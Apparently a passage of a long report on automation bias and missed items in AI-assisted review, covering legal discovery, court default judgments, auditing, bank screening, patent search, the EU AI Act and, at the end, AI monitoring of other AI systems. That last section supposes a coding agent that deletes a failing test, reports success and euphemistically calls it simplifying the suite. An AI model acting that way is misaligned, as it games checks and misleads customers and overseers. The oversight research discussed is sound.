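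Even an expert who judges the same documents twice doesn't make all the same decisions. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. When an archivist later judged the same emails again, the overlap with his earlier decisions was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the category. A tool with 80 percent recall against one expert's judgments may therefore be close to the best that anyone could measure.

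A model can do slightly better than the reviewers whose decisions it learned from. Cormack and Grossman trained one on 2,000 of the Redgrave reviewers' decisions, and its overlap with the expert was 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the reviewers. The difference was small and came from a single case. The result is plausible because a model that learns from many decisions can average out careless mistakes, though it would still learn any mistake the reviewers made consistently.

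Poor unaided review also limits the harm from automation bias. If reviewers would have found few of the documents a tool misses, little is lost when they stop looking for them. An office that rejects a tool because it misses 30 percent of relevant documents may be choosing a manual search that misses more. It has to test both on the same documents to find out.

### Why these fields publish recall

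A party to a lawsuit has an opponent who wants the missing documents and can ask a judge to intervene, whereas a patent examiner has no such opponent at the time of the search. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, reproduces a 2012 ruling in which Judge Andrew Peck wrote that lawyers should aim for a method with higher recall and precision than the alternatives, without costing more than the case justifies. Lawyers therefore need a recall figure to defend their work.

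Recall is also easier to measure in litigation than in patent search, where a sample of 1,000 documents would be too small for a useful estimate. In litigation the collection is fixed, and about 7 percent of the Redgrave documents were relevant, so a sample of that size was enough.

Systematic reviewers publish lists of the studies they included, and other researchers can turn these lists into reference sets. Fletcher and Stevenson's 135 questions and the 102 weather articles both came from published reviews. Like examiners' citations, these lists are incomplete, but the reviewers were at least trying to find everything.

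Vendors and law firms still withhold a lot of information. Redgrave hasn't released its prompts, and Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what heavy use of the AI tool would cost. But Redgrave gave them its data, which they used to dispute Redgrave's main result and to calculate what each tool would have found with and without the reviewers' decisions.

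## What is known about auditors and compliance reviewers?

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report that defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt-collection cases at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, so usually no opponent looks for what the court missed. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company suing can request a default judgment, which it wins without a trial if its paperwork meets the legal requirements. The court's research attorneys check more than a dozen requirements in about four minutes per case.

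Worledge and colleagues re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. They found that 4 percent had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the requirements they studied, although six had a defect of the most serious kind.

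They then built an AI tool with the court's help and tested people with and without it. Their results are the clearest measurement of AI-aided compliance review, though they are clearer for false alarms than for misses.

### Checking a debt-collection file

The study covered seven requirements for cases in which a company buys an old credit-card debt and sues the cardholder. Each file averages about 55 pages. The company must not request more than it asked for in its original complaint. The file must contain a document showing that the cardholder agreed to the debt, and a sworn declaration by someone who knows the records. It must also contain evidence of the amount owed when the bank wrote the debt off, the cardholder's last known address and every sale of the debt since the write-off. The reviewer also has to establish the date of the last payment, because the company has four years from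 then to sue.

For each requirement, the tool retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant, and GPT-4.1, now an old language model, extracts quotes and tables from them. Ordinary software looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with citations that the reviewer can open in the original document.

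This makes commission errors easier to catch, but it offers less protection against omissions. Suppose the complaint gives the last payment as December 2022, but an account statement forty pages later shows it was in 2018. If the tool doesn't retrieve the statement, the reviewer sees a genuine quote supporting the wrong answer. Worledge and colleagues say such retrieval failures were rare in the cases they used to develop the tool.

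### What the law students missed

The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Students had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group. Students with the tool judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 percent for students without it, and took 26 percent less time.

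The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall for each requirement, and these figures are enough to reconstruct the number of errors.

| Requirement | Defects | Missed without tool | Missed with tool | Wrongly rejected without tool | Wrongly rejected with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
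| Balance when written off | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Sales of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement and sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

Aided students made 76 fewer errors, including 68 fewer wrong rejections. Avoiding wrong rejections helps companies with valid claims and courts that would otherwise have to deal with the case again, but it is a different benefit from catching more defects.

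Unaided students missed 25 percent of the defects, and aided students missed 16 percent. That was eight fewer misses, six of them on one requirement, whether the request matches the complaint. Worledge and colleagues attribute the change on that requirement to only one or two cases, since several students could review the same case. On the other requirements, unaided students missed 15 of 71 defects and aided students missed 13. The researchers also counted any requirement that a student hadn't finished within ten minutes as satisfied. Unaided students worked more slowly, so some of their misses may be defects they never got to.

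Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of misses here. A reviewer who approved everything without opening a file would have missed every defect but still made 89 errors, two fewer than the aided students.

The paper also reports the tool's own accuracy but not its recall. By the same reconstruction, the tool alone made about 106 errors. On the debtor's address, it made 23 errors in reviews that included 19 defects, so it could have missed all the defects or none.

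### Tool error or reliance?

The design partly separates the tool's errors from the students' reliance on it, because both groups reviewed the same cases. Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance when the tool was wrong, the aided student agreed with it, and an unaided student got the answer right. They found only a few such cases for each requirement, and aided students corrected most of the tool's mistakes. This is encouraging, and the citations probably helped.

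However, that count combines two kinds of mistake, false alarms and defects that the tool marked "satisfied". The study therefore doesn't show how many tool-missed defects the aided students found compared with the unaided ones, which is the *u* in the joint-recall formula. The researchers could calculate it from their existing data, but the answer would be imprecise. If the tool missed a quarter of the 89 defects, each group would have had only about 22 chances to catch one.

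The results may also differ in a real court. Court staff know the work better than students do but have less than half the time, and they would use the tool for months instead of one evening. They also don't normally work through an explicit checklist, as both groups of students did, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may have improved accuracy. The court approved all six seriously defective requests in a sample of 92, so automation bias could do little further harm there and even a mediocre tool could help a lot. Still, the year-long study that Worledge and colleagues plan with the court should include a group that uses only the checklist, which would be much cheaper than the tool.

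### Financial audit

Auditors have similar tools, but there is much less evidence about them. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG uses AI to scan millions of transactions for anomalies, and that Deloitte uses it to review board minutes and analyse complex contracts.

The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve and monitor their automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six firms tested tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. After release, the firms mainly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

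Like the USPTO's query counts, these usage figures don't show what an auditor overlooks when using the tool, and neither do pre-release tests. The review covers conventional data analysis as well as AI. The firms supplied their information in 2024, and several were already planning to monitor more, so their practices may have improved since.

The firms still have a reasonable case for using the tools. Suppose a ledger has a million entries, 100 of them false, and the auditor has time to examine 200. A random sample of 200 has only about a 2 percent chance of containing a false entry. If a tool places ten of the false entries among the 200 it ranks most suspicious, the auditor is far better off using it. The other 90 remain hidden, but random sampling would almost certainly have missed them too.

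Besides sampling entries, auditors ask why a customer paid twice, read a contract because its date looks odd, and notice when a manager's explanation has changed. The software's plausible list of anomalies could weaken these habits, and testing the software alone can't detect that change.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives an example of how this could happen. An AI tool checks a set of contracts for leases and summarises the relevant passages. The auditor mistakes the result for a complete summary of the contracts and doesn't look for other obligations, such as a likely future payment that the company should have recorded. The tool may have found every lease, which would give it 100 percent recall on its task. The auditor misses the other obligations solely because they misunderstood what the tool had searched for.

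A vague instruction can cause a similar loss. If an auditor asks for a summary of a long contract without saying what matters, the tool may shorten every part about equally and drop the one clause that affects the accounts. The guidance lists omissions among the main faults of language-model output and warns that automation bias can affect people who decide whether an AI system should continue with a task.

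The FRC says a firm may accept a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure still reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit more than the alternatives would. This is sensible and follows the same reasoning as joint recall. But a firm that has never measured a tool's effect on audit quality can't know whether it meets that condition. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the new guidance calls for ongoing monitoring, including of any effect on audit quality.

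In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says the board's amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI or how firms govern their AI tools. Firms therefore assume that older standards allow AI as long as they validate it properly. George Botic, a former acting chair of the board, warned that AI could erode auditors' scepticism if it influenced their judgement without strong governance, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. His successor, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*), but neither statement includes a miss rate.

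Hagy (2026) reports in *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* that QC 1000, a new PCAOB standard on firms' quality-control systems, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The American Institute of CPAs published advice in October warning that AI can distort evidence and audit judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

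Beck and colleagues' experiment on carbon figures resembles one part of an audit, but its participants weren't recruited as auditors, and it mainly tested commission errors. To test the FRC's lease example, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same contracts and amount of time, but give only one group the AI's lease summary. They could then count how many of the other obligations each group found.

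### Payments below the threshold

Banks use software to compare customers' names with sanctions lists and to score payments for signs of money laundering. A score above a chosen threshold produces an alert, which an analyst investigates. If the alert is false, the analyst closes it and records the reason, so the bank can count its false alarms every day. When the software misses a payment it should have flagged, there is no alert and no record. The bank may learn of the payment years later from the police, a regulator or another bank, or never.

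A manager who raises the alert threshold immediately sees fewer false alarms and lower costs, while any extra misses stay hidden. To find some of them, a bank can have analysts investigate a sample of payments that scored just below the threshold, as if those payments had produced alerts.

Suppose the threshold is 80, and 20,000 payments a month score between 70 and 79. Analysts investigate a random 500 of these and find five that the bank should have reported. That suggests about 200 misses a month in this range, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 65 to 465. Even 65 misses a month might be reason enough for the bank to lower the threshold.

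This is an elusion sample drawn from the scores where misses are most likely. It is much more efficient than sampling every payment, but it would miss a launderer whose payments look ordinary enough to score 12. The bank would also need some random samples from the lower scores, though these would usually find nothing. Analysts should receive the sampled payments mixed in with real alerts, so they can't tell which ones scored below the threshold.

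Sanctions screening is easier to test than money-laundering detection because the bank has a list of sanctioned people but no list of launderers. The bank can plant a sanctioned person's name with a different spelling or a missing middle name and check whether the software produces an alert.

Both tests measure the software, not whether people still notice what it misses. A branch employee can report a customer who deposits cash every morning and seems frightened, even if no payment has produced an alert. If employees come to assume that the software would have caught anything serious, they may make fewer of these reports while the software's test results stay the same. A bank could look for this by tracking how many confirmed cases began with an employee's report instead of an alert. That number could also fall because the software had improved, so the bank would need to check it against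 cases the software is known to have missed.

### A second AI that did not catch the errors

The FRC's guidance suggests having one language model review another's work, since different models may have different strengths and biases. The disciplinary case *In re Mitchell* shows how this can fail. In August 2026 the USPTO published an order reprimanding Brian Mitchell, a California patent attorney, over citations that generative AI had invented (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*).

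Mitchell represented Magpul in a patent lawsuit. He had to file a chart defining ten disputed terms in two patents, with citations to the patents and the record of their examination. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that two of the chart's 48 citations were real.

Mitchell told the judge that he had uploaded the record and asked an AI system to find supporting passages. He asked it to confirm that the quotes were verbatim, and then to check its work again, and it reported that it had done both. He then gave the results to a second AI system, which he said "did not catch these errors. Rather, it compounded the problem." In the *Joint Status Report* (Mitchell and Jackson, 2025), which lawyers for both sides filed, he admitted that he had not checked the citations against the source documents as thoroughly as he should have. He also said he had taken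 on more work than he could manage alone.

This was a commission error. The other side's lawyers had the same documents and a strong reason to open them, and they noticed problems with two of the terms. Mitchell then reviewed the rest and found that the problem extended beyond those two.

A second check's usefulness depends on the share of the first tool's errors it catches. If the first tool produces 20 false citations, a reviewer that catches 80 percent of them leaves four, but one misled by their plausible wording leaves all 20, however well it does on other tasks. It is unclear whether Mitchell's second system had the patent record to compare the quotes with. Without the record, it could judge only whether the citations looked right, and citations that a language model invents usually look right.

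The case is one lawyer's failure, and it doesn't show how often AI review works. When a second system catches an error, the lawyer corrects it and nobody hears about it. The case is useful because the error would have been easy to prevent. The Los Angeles tool searches the file for each quote before showing it to anyone, and the same check would have exposed quotes that appeared nowhere in Magpul's record. Mitchell could also have opened the documents himself. At one minute per citation, checking all 48 would have taken less than an hour.

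Neither method would help the auditor in the FRC's lease example. Every quote in the lease summary could be genuine, and a second AI that checked the quotes against the contracts would rightly approve them all. Somebody would have to reread the contracts, looking for something other than leases, to find the unrecorded obligation.

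## Which working practices reduce misses?

A remedy for omission errors has to make people look again, and do so effectively. In the joint-recall formula, this raises *u*, the chance that a person finds a relevant item the tool missed. Two remedies have direct experimental support: having people form their own view before they see the tool's, and letting them experience the tool's misses in training. Both experiments used tasks very different from document search, and nobody appears to have published a test of any remedy on patent examiners using an AI search tool.

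### Searching before opening the tool

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the carbohydrates. In one design, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these designs with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with giving no AI help.

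The simulated AI answered a quarter of the questions wrong, always because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to omissions, since people could still see the missed ingredient on the plate.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Person prompted to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
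| When the AI overlooked it | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Thinking first recovered a little under half of what people lost by using the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, and none improved the overall result. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67 percent if they had to think first. Those who had to think first probably rejected some good advice, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

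Taken at face value, these figures mean that thinking first is worthwhile when the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. The best patent model in the test by Wang and colleagues had a recall of 46 percent, far below that. A threshold from a study of meal photographs can't be applied to patent offices, but thinking first should help more with a weak tool than with a strong one.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an office that chose its procedure by surveying examiners might choose a less effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole task right 11 percent of the time with these designs and 2 percent without them. Other people improved from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant.

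In a patent search, the equivalent is to finish a keyword and classification search before opening the AI tool, so that the examiner has their own list to compare with the tool's. This adds a few hours, and the examiner starts without any synonyms that the tool's results would have suggested. They can recover those synonyms by running another keyword query afterwards.

### Training with the tool's misses

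In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students knew about the misses.

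In the main test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only received the warning also missed it, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group had also checked the system more often while the aid was silent.

The experiment had only 23 usable participants, so these percentages correspond to roughly eight students out of ten and two out of eleven. The difference is still too large to dismiss as chance. It nearly disappeared at the next miss, which 22 percent of the warned group and again 18 percent of the trained group failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training.

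The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of all the students followed it, and the rate was almost the same in every group. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when the aid was silent.

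Training for examiners therefore has to show them what the tool misses. To raise *u*, the trainer should let them use the tool to search on a past application, then show them the decisive document it left out and how another examiner found it. Showing them twenty irrelevant results would instead teach them to read the list critically, which they probably do already. Half a day of training a year works out to about three minutes per application for an examiner who handles 80 a year.

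*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the 2008 study, which Manzey also co-wrote, if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. But the 2008 study tested people right after training, so it can't show whether the effect would survive six months of good results from a tool.

### Explanations and coverage statements

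Developers often respond to over-reliance by having the software explain its output. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person easily check the answer. They tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation made such checking possible, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with the AI also did better without the explanations. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made checking possible, so the pattern may look clearer than the evidence justifies.

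One of their examples is a maze. If an AI says the maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check it by following the line. But if the line runs into a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, a highlighted passage lets an examiner confirm in a minute that a document describes a deceleration sensor, but explanations of twenty documents can't prove that the search didn't miss another relevant one. Explanations can reduce commission errors and save time, but they do not raise *u* unless the examiner spends the saved time searching elsewhere.

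A bad explanation can also make people reject a good result. Suppose the tool ranks the headgear application first but highlights a paragraph about its chin strap. An examiner in a hurry may dismiss the application before reading about the inertia switch. Fok and Weld point out that such an explanation doesn't help even a more careful person, who has to solve the problem from scratch.

A statement of what the tool did not cover is more useful against omissions, because the examiner can act on it. From "Searched patent documents only; ignored drawings", the helmet examiner would know to look at product manuals and open the figures of mechanical patents. Once the developer has written the statement, using it takes almost no effort. No experiment described here tested such statements, and the warned students' results suggest that a general warning that the tool can make mistakes would help little.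 Even a specific statement can list only known gaps, so it would not reveal that the tool had ranked the headgear application 4,000th.

### Another person, another route

A second examiner who checks the first one's list will mostly catch commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding people who see the same output does not reliably solve the problem. In the earlier model, pairs of examiners found more when only one used the tool.

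A complete second search of every application would double the search time, which no office with a backlog will accept. A four-hour blind search on one application in twenty would add an average of 12 minutes per application. It would prevent few misses directly, but the office would learn how often they occur and in which technologies.

A single examiner can get part of the same benefit by switching to a method that fails for different reasons, such as classification search or citation following. To follow citations, the examiner takes a relevant document and checks what it cites and which later documents cite it. The later documents may be too recent to count as prior art, but their citation lists can lead to older ones. For example, a 2015 patent on a motorcycle jacket with lights might cite both the brake lamp that the tool found and the headgear application that it missed.

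The evidence for switching search methods is indirect. The Medline and hand searches for diabetes trials failed for different reasons, and together they missed very few trials. Similarity search also does poorly across fields, which suggests that another method could help most there. But following citation chains repeats earlier examiners' oversights, and classification search repeats contractors' mistakes in assigning classes. Running a second AI tool is quicker than either, but it is probably the least independent of the first search.

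### Planting items to keep attention up

Planted items can measure how hard people look, and they might also make people look harder. The best evidence for this is that the warned students in Bahner and colleagues' study did much better after a single real failure. However, those students could discover their mistake because an unnoticed fault pushed the life-support system into an extreme state. An examiner gets no such signal, so a planted item would need to come with feedback to have the same effect.

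A patent office could test whether examiners find documents that the AI tool misses. It would choose an application for which a foreign examiner has already cited a decisive document, then remove that document from the tool's results but leave it in the database. Before the examiner sends the first office action, the software would restore the document and tell the examiner about the test. The test would take a few minutes, and no applicant would receive an invalid patent because of it.

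Too many tests could make examiners distrust the tool's good results. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because students who had experienced missed alarms still followed the aid's diagnoses as readily as the others. It doesn't show how often an office would have to repeat the test, because both misses came within one 100-minute session.

### Protecting search time

None of these practices helps an examiner who has no time to carry them out. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research finding that when promotions reduced the hours patent examiners received per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other things about how people work, and the research did not involve AI tools. But it provides evidence from the core work of real patent offices, which the laboratory studies can't.

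Giving examiners more search time is also the most expensive remedy. One more hour for each of the USPTO's 527,000 annual applications would take more than 500,000 examiner hours a year. Naito doubts that offices can keep up by hiring, because AI also makes applications easier to write. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. If the workload grew by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of examiners would keep up with only 2.6 years of growth. Naito's growth model is uncalibrated and one month of filings doesn't establish a trend, but an office that promises examiners eight hours per search should also plan for a surge in applications.

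A cheaper first step is to keep the time allowance unchanged when a new tool arrives. The office could spend a year measuring what examiners do with the time the tool saves before deciding whether to cut their hours.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The people who oversee such a system must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

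The awareness duty applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

Neither duty applies yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the start date as December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

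Most patent and document search tools will probably fall outside Article 14 because they won't count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples for courts, places software that searches case evidence for a judge outside the high-risk category and exempts an advanced search engine for case law. Software that reads the facts of a case and selects the precedents is high-risk. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines also exclude systems used by lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. The Commission reasons that a tool which only retrieves evidence does not evaluate it, but a judge can't weigh evidence that the search missed.

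Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the awareness duty falls on the provider, who is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias. They fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that work, since under Article 14 people must also be able to oversee the system effectively.

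Two of the experiments show that warnings are not enough to prevent misses. Most of the warned students in the life-support experiment still missed the first failure, and the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment prescribed most of the unflagged dangerous drugs despite instructions to always check the reference. Warnings may still do some good, since neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison.

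Enforcement would be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision can't prove automation bias and that courts often have no independent way of knowing the right answer. A regulator would probably rely on experts to examine records, for example to check whether reviewers approved cases too quickly. Providers might also protect themselves by encouraging people to doubt everything, and people would then override correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally could be the gold standard, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive.

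Article 14 has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This protects well against false matches but doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, because there is no match to confirm.

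### One patent search in eight hours

The following protocol applies these remedies to the helmet application. The suggested times fit the eight to ten hours an American examiner typically has.

| Step | Time | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the claim's elements, their synonyms and two neighbouring fields | 30 min | Inference from the vocabulary failures in the STAIRS study |
| 2. Search by keyword and classification with the AI tool closed, and save the results | 3 h | Experiment on meal photographs (Buçinca and colleagues) |
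| 3. Run the AI tool and read its first 30 documents | 1 h 30 min | Software tests of recall |
| 4. Search what the tool does not cover, such as journals and product manuals | 1 h | Inference |
| 5. Follow citations from the best documents and browse a neighbouring category | 1 h 15 min | Inference, with indirect evidence from other fields |
| 6. Reread up to ten borderline documents that the tool did not list | 30 min | Inference from the mammogram studies |
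| 7. Compare the two lists, decide whether to stop, and record the reasons | 15 min | Inference |

In step 1, the examiner writes "headgear" beside "helmet" and names motorcycles as a neighbouring field. If they also think of "inertia switch", step 2 finds the headgear application, and they can stop if it defeats every claim. If they don't think of the term, the tool may return a motorcycle brake lamp document that uses it in step 3, and a new keyword query takes five minutes. Step 5 gives them another chance to find the application, through the lamp document's citations or the vehicle signalling category. Step 6 is for an examiner who saw the application in step 2 but set it aside, and might otherwise take its absence from the tool's list as confirmation of that decision.

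The order is compatible with the American rule, which does not specify when examiners must run Similarity Search. Saving the step 2 list alongside the tool's results would let the office compare the two searches, since the examiner finished the first before seeing the second.

The annual training and the blind search of one application in twenty would together add about 15 minutes per application on average. Experiments support the training, while the case for the blind search rests on the joint-recall model.

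With only four hours, the examiner could spend 20 minutes on step 1, 90 on step 2, an hour on the tool's results, and 70 minutes on steps 4 and 5. Dropping step 2 would save the most time, and much of what it finds will turn up again in the tool's list, but it is the only step in which the examiner searches without knowing what the tool found.

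## What does this mean for people who use AI to check other AI systems?

Suppose a company's coding agent handles ten million jobs a month and leaves a transcript of each, with the request, the agent's messages and every command it ran. In some jobs, the agent couldn't get a failing test to pass, so it deleted the test and told the customer that everything worked. The company wants to find those transcripts. A person who spends two minutes on each can read roughly 5,000 a month, so a second model reads all ten million and flags the suspicious ones for people to read.

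Using one AI model to check another's transcripts is a form of document search in which the relevant items are transcripts that show undesirable behaviour. A bad transcript that the checking model doesn't flag is a tool-missed item. In the joint-recall formula, *u* is the share of these that reviewers find some other way, such as through a keyword search or a customer's complaint. The vocabulary problem also applies, because an agent that deleted a test is unlikely to have written "I cheated" and may well have written that it "simplified the test suite".

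With millions of transcripts, *u* will be close to zero unless the company pays people to read transcripts the AI didn't flag. It can be much higher in code review, where the reviewer has the whole change on screen next to the AI's comments. Most of the experiments resemble code review, because participants saw a complete item and an AI's opinion of it.

### Showing people a verdict, or only the evidence

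In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked facts in text written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences, its verdict was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for paid raters working without it.

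The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared the groups on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On sentences the AI had got wrong, raters who saw the verdict with either the reasoning and evidence or the confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. All the aided raters had read several warnings that the material could be misleading.

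Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did better. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they were correct 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These raters had to reach a verdict themselves, which probably explains why the AI's mistakes did them no measurable harm. However, their accuracy doesn't indicate whether they did fewer web searches of their own.

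In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than unaided raters. A company that measured the benefit of the display once and then kept using it would have missed this change.

### Fewer corrections of the model's mistakes

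*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to tasks closer to AI oversight. It used 1,886 questions, some of which asked people to detect deception. On the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28 to 38 percent. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. This comparison used only 122 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

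Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, including plans that an AI agent might carry out and possible lies by models. One form of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted.

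| Share of items people judged correctly | Unaided | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong (candidate answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All items (candidate answers) | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items (smaller questions) | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Unsafe agent plans (candidate answers) | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Unsafe agent plans (smaller questions) | 89.7% | 84.9% |

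The first two rows come close to measuring *u*, since they compare people with and without help on the items the model got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unaided people got about 500 of these right, while people who saw its candidate answers got about 280 right. The aided group also got about 190 more items right where Sonnet was correct, which offset most of the loss, so overall accuracy changed little.

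The last two rows cover all unsafe plans, including those the model classified as unsafe. People approved more unsafe plans with help, but they also became more accurate on safe plans, so the help may have made them more willing to approve plans in general rather than less careful.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the groups may have differed in something other than the help. The raters were paid online workers, not specialists. Rishub Jain worked on all three studies, so they do not independently confirm one another.

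The rationales themselves seem to have misled people. On a test about lying models, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another of its candidates was right. When people chose one of the candidates in those cases, they chose the right one only 11 percent of the time, compared with at least a third if they had picked at random. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden the model's ranking, so people weren't just taking the first on the list.

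### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

In an influential early experiment on AI help with code review, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python programming experience, then spent about 50 minutes on each review.

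CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors did, but it also flagged more trivial issues and more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, reviewers who could see its critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem was serious. Second raters who had no critiques rated only 6 percent of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The gap exaggerates the critic's effect because the 24 percent figure covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem. Even so, one person's "flawless" rating was weak evidence that an answer had no problems.

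CriticGPT is obsolete, and its successors work at a much larger scale. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, as well as every change inside the company, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They wanted comments with the highest expected value:

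value = P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

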